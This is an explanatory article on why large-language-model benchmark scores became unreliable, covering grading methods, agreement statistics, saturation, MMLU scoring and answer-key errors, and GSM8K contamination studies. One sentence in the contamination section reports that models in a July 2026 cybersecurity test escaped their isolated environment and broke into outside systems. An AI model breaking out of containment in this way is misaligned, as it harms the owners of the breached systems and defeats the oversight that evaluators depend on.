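# Why benchmark scores for large language models became unreliable, and the use of GPT-4 as an automatic judge

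## What a benchmark score is and how answers get graded

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, having learned from a vast body of writing which piece tends to come next. Developers, buyers and regulators compare these models largely by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each model's outputs, and evaluators use the scores to rank the models. Since 2023, scoring has often included grading by a second language model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model that evaluators widely used as a grader.

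People care about a benchmark score mainly as evidence of what a system can do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon (the ability of interest), the task that stands in for it, and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer.

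### Four ways to grade an answer

The most common grading method uses an answer key, a stored list of correct answers. A script compares the model's final answer with the key and awards a point for a match. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score and 40.7% used only exact matching. This method costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. It suits arithmetic, factual questions and multiple choice, though multiple-choice tests can be gamed and rarely resemble what people use models for.

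The money goes into writing the questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that this cost rises as models improve, because a question separates the best models only if its difficulty is close to their level, and few people can write such a question and vouch for the answer. Their economic model assumes that the cost rises ever more steeply, but they did not measure this.

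Code needs a different grading method, because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. Evaluators therefore run the program and check its results against a set of tests. Somebody has to write the tests and set up an environment in which the program can run, but after that grading takes only computing time. The same method can also grade some mathematics. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a set of unsolved problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. Tests cover only what their author thought of, so a broken program can pass if the tests are too loose, and a correct program that solves the problem in an unexpected way can fail if they are too narrow.

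*Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of explaining T cells, a kind of immune cell, to a young child to introduce its tool for inspecting grades that models give. An answer key could list fifty good explanations, and a model could still write another good one that matched none of them. Counting shared words doesn't solve this, because an answer can repeat most of the stored text and get the one important fact backwards. Some qualities that matter, such as whether an explanation suits its reader, also have no stored answer to compare against. The explanation in the example used simple words, but it described T cells "shooting their special microscopic guns". That is lively but may be unsuitable for a small child. Letters, summaries and advice are hard to grade for the same reasons.

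People can grade such answers by marking each one against criteria or by pairwise comparison, in which the grader sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Human preference is the natural measure for qualities that depend on the reader's opinion, such as tone or style, and expert marking also works for long technical answers. Epoch AI recounts that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria they applied to the human contestants. But qualified people must spend hours reading each new batch of answers. Kim and colleagues note that developers who face hundreds of outputs often look at a few and overgeneralize.

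A model judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a person. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the question, the answer or pair of answers, and instructions about what counts as good, then takes the grade from the model's reply. Each grade takes one call to a model, so a team can grade thousands of answers without recruiting anyone. Model judges came into use as questions became open-ended, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, part of a course on training models from human feedback; the first systematic trial was MT-Bench, in which researchers tested GPT-4 as a judge. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used a model judge for at least part of the score, including 3.1% that used a model judge alone, compared with 13.0% that used human ratings.

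The judge is cheap to use, but somebody must check whether its grades are any good, which is hard to do from a bare score such as "3 out of 5". When Kim and colleagues gave ten practitioners grades tied to particular fragments of each answer, the practitioners found 48% more faulty verdicts than they did with overall scores and written justifications. More often, people grade a sample of the same answers and compare their grades with the judge's.

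### How closely two graders agree

The simplest way to compare two graders is the agreement rate, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. Suppose a model judge and a human each grade 200 pairs of answers, where each pair has one answer from model A and one from model B, and must pick a winner without ties. If they agree on 170 pairs, the agreement rate is 85%.

How impressive that is depends on how often they would have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

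kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave their usual share of A and B verdicts but assigned them at random. If each picks A half the time, they both pick A in a quarter of the pairs and both pick B in another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50. If each picks A 90% of the time, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

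| How often each grader picks A | Both pick A | Both pick B | They differ | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85 pairs | 85 pairs | 30 pairs | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 165 pairs | 5 pairs | 30 pairs | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the lopsided case, the human preferred B in 20 pairs, and the judge agreed on only five of them. A judge that always answered "A" would have agreed with the human on 180 pairs, ten more than the real judge, but its kappa would be 0. When nearly all verdicts go one way, kappa depends on a handful of items, so it is best read alongside the raw agreement rate.

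Human graders do not agree perfectly with one another either. Bean and colleagues had a second expert review 46 of their papers using the same questionnaire. The two sets of answers averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, a variant that treats every option as equally likely by chance. That is about halfway between chance and full agreement, so a model judge that disagrees with one human grader is not necessarily wrong.

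### Saturation, contamination and construct validity

A correctly graded score can still be uninformative. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the maximum, that it no longer separates them. If the five best models all score between 93% and 95%, their order may be little more than luck. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took a long time to saturate, but Epoch AI judged it "clearly saturated" by May 2026.

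Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to solve the problem. Contamination can happen without cheating, because the same web page can easily end up in both a benchmark and the training data. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reported that many benchmarks took their material from sites such as Reddit and Wikihow, and Kearns names Reddit among the sources of training text.

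Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Contestants can't use a calculator, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on AIME but do badly on the same kind of problem with larger numbers, so a high score is better evidence of skill at AIME problems than of mathematical ability in general.

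### The "evaluation crisis"

On March 2, 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on X that there was "an evaluation crisis". TBPN Digest's *Timeline* (2025), a talk-show summary from the following day, quotes him as saying "I don't really know how good these models are right now". It reports his view that the measures people had relied on were no longer useful or had become targets for gaming. These included MMLU, an exam whose score depended on who ran it; SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks; and Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from public votes. Karpathy thought a collection of private evaluations might help, but was not sure.

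When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, people disagreed about how much better it was. Karpathy posted answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts and let the public vote without knowing which model wrote which. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a writer who reviews each major model, reports in *On GPT-4.5* that voters preferred GPT-4 on four of the five, and that he did too. Five prompts are too few to tell whether the public has poor taste or the improvement was not visible. Mowshowitz also complained that the standard evaluations were of little help and that informal impressions rested on tiny samples.

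Sebastian Ruder, a language researcher, had made the same complaint the previous year, when he wrote of a "benchmark crisis" in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*. These are opinions, though, and two surveys give a better idea of how widespread the problem is.

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out the irrelevant ones, after the team compared its decisions with human labels on 50 papers. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Only 16.0% of these used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so it describes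 academic practice better than industry practice.

The missing statistics matter most when scores are close. Suppose one model gets 92% on a 400-question test and another gets 88%. The standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions is roughly the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, which makes the standard error of the gap about 2.1 points. The four-point lead is then 1.9 standard errors, just below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. Comparing the models question by question might show whether the lead is significant, but a table of percentages doesn't include the data needed to do that.

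In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from large developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each benchmark, they calculated *R* by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. Their saturation index, exp(−*R*²), approaches 1 as the top five scores get closer together. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

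The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it sounds because it depends on how the formula counts questions. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. The 400 questions in the example above would therefore count as 20. If the 92% and 88% belonged to the best and fifth-best models, the index would be 0.84, or "high". With all 400 questions counted, it would be 0.03, or "low". When the researchers reran their data with full counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although most of the others moved just one band and the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed. The study is therefore a better guide to which benchmarks are most saturated than to how many are saturated.

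A high index does not prove that a test is bad. Models may have mastered the task, or they may all be stuck at the same low score. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude only that saturation makes a small difference in scores weaker evidence of a real difference in ability.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for what keeps a benchmark useful. Saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than those with closed ones. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out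 a benefit.

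## MMLU, an exam whose score depended on who ran it

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was the exam on Karpathy's list of measures that had stopped being useful. Its creators had wanted a test that would last. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that the best models had passed human performance on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year of its release. Models matched human performance on GLUE's harder replacement about a year after it was released.

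For the new exam, students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and 14,079 of them make up the test. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because written answers were notoriously hard to grade.

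The exam was hard in 2020. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9%, and its smaller versions did about as well as chance. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human scores on the source exams where they could find it and "an educated guess" where they couldn't.

MMLU then became the standard headline score. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, found it prominent in the evaluation of virtually every language model. It was convenient because one percentage summed up 57 subjects, a script could mark the answers, and anyone could download the questions. Each question had four options and a fixed answer, so a model's score also seemed hard to dispute.

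### Three ways to mark the same answer

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, runs a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2023 its users noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. One user blamed the scoring code in a forum post titled *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*. Hugging Face investigated and published *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, which traced the gap to differences among three programs that were all supposed to run MMLU.

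The programs differed in how they turned a language model's probabilities into an A, B, C or D. The model reads the question and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next. For example, if the correct answer is C, the model might give 30% to "Zygote", 25% to "C", 15% to "A" and less to everything else.

The code from MMLU's creators compares the probabilities the model gives the four answer letters and ignores all other tokens. C, the correct answer, is the most likely of the four, so the model earns the point, even though its actual output would have been "Zygote". HELM, a testing framework from Stanford, scored the text the model would actually produce, so the model earns no point for the same question.

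The leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit lab. The Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", by multiplying the probabilities of each answer's tokens. Suppose the model gives the letter C a 25% chance and the wording after it a 2% chance, while the letter A gets 15% and its wording 10%. Then C gets 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 and A gets 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the Harness records A, which is wrong. Long answers tend to lose because they have more probabilities to multiply, and only some evaluators correct for length.

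There were small differences in the prompts too. The Harness, for instance, left out the line that names the subject. Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models and got these scores, in percent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
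| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower under the Harness, which put it behind Falcon-40B, a rival open model. Weak models scored higher. GPT-NeoX-20B was barely above chance under the other two programs but reached 33.3% under the Harness, perhaps because it could sometimes identify the right wording but not connect it to a letter. It's hard to say which program was correct. Comparing only the letters helps a weak model by ruling out every irrelevant reply, while reading the text it generates lowers its score when it doesn't follow the format. EleutherAI's contributors changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard.

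Evaluators can't see the probabilities that many commercial models produce, so they increasingly had to score the written reply. When Mai and Liang reran MMLU in 2024, they had every model write the letter of its answer. Anthropic's Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they told it to reply with a single letter. Seven of the 25 models they tested scored more than two points below their developers' figures, and none scored more than two points above. GPT-4 fell from 86.4% to 82.4% and Claude 3 Opus from 86.8% to 84.6%, which widened Claude's lead from 0.4 points to 2.2.

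The choice of prompt could decide which model scored higher. Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra and compared it with GPT-4's 86.4%, but Gemini Ultra had written out its reasoning before answering, whereas GPT-4 had seen five solved examples and then answered directly. When Gemini Ultra was tested using GPT-4's method, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. *When Benchmarks are Targets*, by Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, reports that even reordering the answer options can change a ranking.

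### Mistakes in the answer key

Standard code would fix these discrepancies, but it would still mark answers against the same key. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked whether that key was right. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and traced them to their original source where they could. The team released the reviewed questions as MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of them contained an error. Adjusted for the subjects' different sizes, the estimate for the whole exam is 6.49%.

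Virology was the worst subject, with flaws in 57 of its 100 questions. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the 100. In other subjects, an econometrics question referred to a missing "equation 16", and some chemistry questions had lost option D because a copying error had turned part of the question into option A. Three reviewers compared their verdicts in five of the subjects. Their agreement on whether a question was flawed, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 and was 0.67 in virology, so the number of flawed virology questions is somewhat uncertain.

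When Gema and colleagues dropped the flawed virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B, a later Meta model, rose from 16th place to first. The rise is less dramatic than it sounds because only 43 questions remained, four models shared first place, and the models in fifth place got just one more question wrong.

Across the whole exam, an error rate of 6.49% means about 914 flawed questions out of 14,079. A model that knew everything would score 93.5% by matching the key on all the sound questions. If it also matched the key on a quarter of the flawed ones, as it would by guessing, it would score 95.1%. This isn't a strict limit, because some flawed questions are merely unclear and a good model may still choose the expected option. But a model that scored 99% would have to agree with many of the key's mistakes.

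A two-point gap between two models, say 88% and 90%, is about 282 questions. The standard error of the gap is only 0.37 points on a test this long, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. Lucky guesses on the flawed questions are not enough to explain it either. If both models guessed at random on all 914, their scores would typically differ by about 19 questions, or 0.13 points.

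A systematic difference could still produce the gap, though. Suppose the two models do equally well on the sound questions, but one matches the key on 25% of the flawed ones and the other on 56%. The second would lead by two points. It might match that many if it had memorised the published key through contamination. Gema and colleagues saw a hint of this in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. When both models are run through the same code, a two-point lead on MMLU therefore probably reflects a real difference between them, though not necessarily a difference in knowledge.

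Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used statistics to find the suspicious ones. They start from the usual practice of summing up a model in one average score. If that score captures everything the test can reveal about a model's ability, then the chance that a model answers a question correctly follows a formula called the Rasch model:

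P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. Better models then have a better chance on every question, and models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other right. A question that weak models answer correctly and strong ones miss doesn't fit this pattern, often because its answer key is wrong.

The Stanford team measured how well each question's results correlated with those of the others. It used these correlations to pick the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine test sets, four of them drawn from MMLU, and gave them to reviewers. In the worst set, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. The answer key for one question in MMLU's clinical section wrongly stated that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. Some flaws were in the grading, such as a GSM8K grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The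 method can flag a good question if it requires a skill that otherwise strong models lack, and it works best with results from 60 to 80 varied models.

Truong and colleagues examined nine benchmarks. Their one-in-twenty figure comes from an earlier study and is the share of invalid questions in a single benchmark, GSM8K. Stanford HAI's news summary, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), instead reported that as many as one in twenty benchmarks, out of thousands, were invalid. The 84% is not an error rate, because the reviewers saw only questions that already looked suspicious.

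### What happened above 90%

MMLU's few hundred bad questions mattered little when models scored 44%, but a great deal once the best models were missing only a thousand or so questions. The Nature paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), cites MMLU scores above 90% as a reason for writing a harder test. By July 2026, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), leading models routinely scored above 90%. Because the practical ceiling was near 95%, their scores could differ by at most a few points.

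Developers have since moved away from MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. It warns that a company may drop a test because of cost or image as well as saturation. Hugging Face had already replaced the tests on its leaderboard, explaining in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that models were reaching human level on MMLU and that some newer ones showed signs of contamination.

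One replacement was MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions that need more reasoning, but leading models soon scored high on it. A May table in *OpenCompass* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 89.3% and the next five models in its overall ranking between 84.0% and 86.2%. In June, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) recorded 91.5% for Anthropic's new model.

Scores this high often need checking, though they may reflect real mastery. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

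*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs and other institutes, examined how models reached their answers. The researchers kept only questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly, and had a model judge compare pairs of correct solutions. They used these comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions. Their error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as able as the average earlier one, which is all a saturated score allows. The method was less reliable in mathematics and science, where it did no better than that assumption in four of the ten periods tested.

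### Easy questions, answered every time

An average score also doesn't show whether a model that got a question right would get it right again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test designed to check this. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

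The team at Google tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants.

Much of this drop is expected because small risks of error compound. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The stricter measure is still useful because anyone who wants to automate a routine job cares about repeated success, and because it separates models that score about the same on a single try. The top five were within about two points of one another on one try but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader. With only 136 families, the gap between first and fifth is convincing, but gaps of three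 or four points are not.

The results are weaker evidence about exams like MMLU than the contrast in scores might suggest. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and MMLU has no pictures. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues included an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and a human reviewer found the failure absurd. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model fails on ordinary easy questions, where it probably does better.

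## GSM8K and a newly written copy of it

MMLU's results were only weak evidence of contamination, because nobody had a clean version of the exam for comparison. The data company Scale AI paid people to write a clean version of GSM8K.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 math word problems from OpenAI, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Human writers wrote the problems, of which roughly 7,500 are for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one, a farmer gets 68 gallons of milk one morning, 82 that evening, and 18 fewer the next morning than on the first. She sells all but 24 gallons at $3.50 each, and the model has to work out that she earns $616.

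Such problems were hard for models in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend in their results and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to solve 80% of them. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, nearly eight million times fewer. That model was trained on synthetic problems, which another language model wrote when shown a grade-school problem and asked for ten similar ones. By June 2024 the best models scored above 95%.

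This could mean that models had learned to reason through arithmetic, or that they had memorised the test problems, which had been online since 2021, or practised on close imitations. According to *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, some Aquila2 and Qwen models could repeat GSM8K problems word for word, much as later models recited solutions to coding tests.

### Writing the copy

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) named the new test GSM1k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps, so that the mix of short and long problems matched the original. The writers could not use chatbots or paraphrase the examples. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed.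 Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final audit. Because large numbers are harder for models, the team dropped more problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems.

The experiment only works if the two tests are equally hard. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in sets of five, and they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a timed trial, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, but that is too few people to rule out a modest difference. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests, but this is weak evidence too, since one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either. The most convincing evidence is that many models in the main results lost no points on GSM1k, when nearly all of them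 should have if it were much harder.

### Which models lost points

Zhang and colleagues ran 63 models on both tests. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 |
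| Llama 3 70B | 81.7 | 80.6 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | +3.8 |

Seventeen models fell by more than chance would easily explain. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time lost almost nothing. (The 10% drop that *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* gives for Phi and Mistral models comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

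The gap for any single model is less reliable. With a different prompt, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank to 2.3 points and Phi-3 Medium's disappeared. DeepSeek-Math 7B went from a gain of 3.1 points to a loss of 6.4. The first prompt seems to have suited it badly, since it solved only 18.7% of GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra mathematical training, lost about seven points with both prompts.

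A drop also doesn't mean that a model had only memorized answers. Phi-2's score fell by about six points, but it still solved half of the new problems, roughly as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

The strong models' scores may have held steady because their developers were more careful to keep the test out of the training data, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one of its models. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from only one company.

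The researchers then tested whether the models that lost most were also the ones most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text. For each model they calculated

(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it, and *c* is the number of characters in the text. A higher value means that the model finds the text more predictable, as it would if it had trained on it. The rank correlation between this value and the drop was 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two put the models in exactly the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. (The abstract labels the figure *r*², but the analysis itself treats it as the correlation.)

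Memorised text probably explains some of the drop, but far from all of it. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest likelihood of any model and its Instruct version the highest, yet they lost about the same amount. Math-Shepherd had a fairly low likelihood and one of the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on data resembling the benchmark, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it, either of which would raise a score without the model seeing a test question.

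### Looking for contamination

The simplest way to look for contamination is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. Developers often do this before training and delete the matches. Outsiders usually can't, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that such audits depend on partial knowledge of what a model trained on. Word matching also misses paraphrases and translations. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test questions.

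Likelihood tests check for contamination without access to the training data. The GSM1k team looked for suspiciously high probabilities on test questions. Other tests check whether a model gives the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one, which would suggest that it had trained on the whole file. But these tests need probabilities that many commercial models don't provide, and later stages of training can hide the signal. Even if a model did see test questions in training, this may not have raised its score. The developers of the Llemma models found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet those models scored almost the same on GSM8K and GSM1k.

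A newly written copy measures the gap in scores directly, however the leaked material was worded. It can't show what caused the gap, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets distorts the measurement. It takes less work to alter the old questions by changing the names and numbers or adding an irrelevant clause. This gives an endless supply of variants, but each keeps the structure of its original, so they cover only a small part of the range of possible word problems. A model might also fail a variant because the numbers are larger, not because it had memorised the original.

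Angulo and colleagues sort contamination by what would have prevented it:

| Type | What gives the answer away | What guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question in the training data, even reworded or translated | Keeping the test private |
| Derivative | The document behind the question, such as a published medical case | Tracking sources, or asking questions that combine several |
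| Temporal | An outcome that became known before training ended | Asking about later events |
| Distributional | Many training questions with the same pattern | Checking scores on altered or regenerated questions |
| Acquired | An answer the model finds during the test, for example online | Isolating the model and reading its logs |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination, where a model trains on the test questions themselves. GSM1k's questions were new, but they were deliberately written to resemble GSM8K's. A model trained on thousands of similar problems could therefore do equally well on both tests. Whether that counts as contamination depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Such training is a good way to learn school arithmetic, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of general reasoning.

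In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, though the evaluators had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings.

The taxonomy is more useful as a list of things to worry about than as a measuring tool. When two outside reviewers used a checklist based on it to assess 29 documents, their median kappa was only 0.21. They disagreed mostly about when an item applied.

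### How much exposure adds

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) estimated the effect of exposure by deliberately exposing models. It used 2,048 programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task offered four values, and an arbitrary private list determined which was correct. A model that had never seen the list could only guess and would be right about 25% of the time.

Singh split the tasks in each language in half and made two versions of each model, using small sets of extra weights called adapters. One version trained on the answers to the first half and the other on the answers to the second. For each task, only one of the two versions had therefore trained on the answer, which rules out the possibility that the leaked tasks were easier.

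Exposure raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B by 3.22 points in SQL and 7.20 in Python. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, a larger model from Google, by 10.66 and 4.26 points. All four 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The average gain was 6.33 points on the original tasks and 6.28 after Singh reworded them, so rewording leaked questions may do little to remove the advantage. Renaming the tables or data fields, a deeper change, still left an average gain of 4.05 points.

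This is good evidence that exposure can raise scores, but the size of the effect won't carry over to a test like GSM8K. Each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, far more often than a question might appear by accident. The tasks also couldn't be solved by reasoning, whereas a model that can already solve 90% of GSM8K can gain at most ten points from a leak. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

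### Whether the ranking survives

Inflated scores would matter less if the models stayed in the right order. The best evidence that they might comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models barely changed. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can rank models well even when its scores are inaccurate.

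Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, has made the fullest case for this view. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), he argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings, not scores. In an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and he is described in the introduction as considering them broken but fixable. The field advanced even though researchers put test sets online and competed over them for years, when statistical theory called for locking them away.

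Hardt is more cautious about language models. In an essay with the same title as the book, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he points out that evaluators no longer know or control what a model trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it "simply crammed better for the test". He proposes training every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), which Hardt co-wrote, found that rankings from different benchmarks agreed much better after this training. A single underlying factor then accounted for 85% of the variation in scores.

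GSM1k can be used to check how well rankings hold up without that step. Across all 63 models, the rank correlation between GSM8K and GSM1k scores is about 0.99. GPT-4o is first on both tests, and the same seven models fill the top seven places. This gives only limited support to Hardt's general argument, because the models range from GPT-2, at under 1%, to GPT-4o, at 93%, and almost any arithmetic test would put most of them in the same order.

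People usually choose between models that are much closer together. Among the 14 that scored between 75% and 85% on GSM8K, the correlation is only about 0.7. Some of the change in ranking is noise, since each score has a standard error of about one point, but Math-Shepherd's fall from 12th place to 20th is too large to be noise. It scored 0.9 points higher than Llama 3 70B on GSM8K but 5.2 points lower on GSM1k, so anyone choosing between them by GSM8K score would have picked the model that was worse at new problems. With the second prompt, Math-Shepherd scored 0.5 points higher on GSM8K and 10.3 points lower on GSM1k.

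So the models' ranking stayed the same where the differences were large but sometimes changed where they were small, which fits Hardt's warning about cramming. His remedy shows which model is best after extra training, but many buyers want to know which is best as sold. It also requires the evaluator to be able to train every model in the comparison.

### The price of new questions

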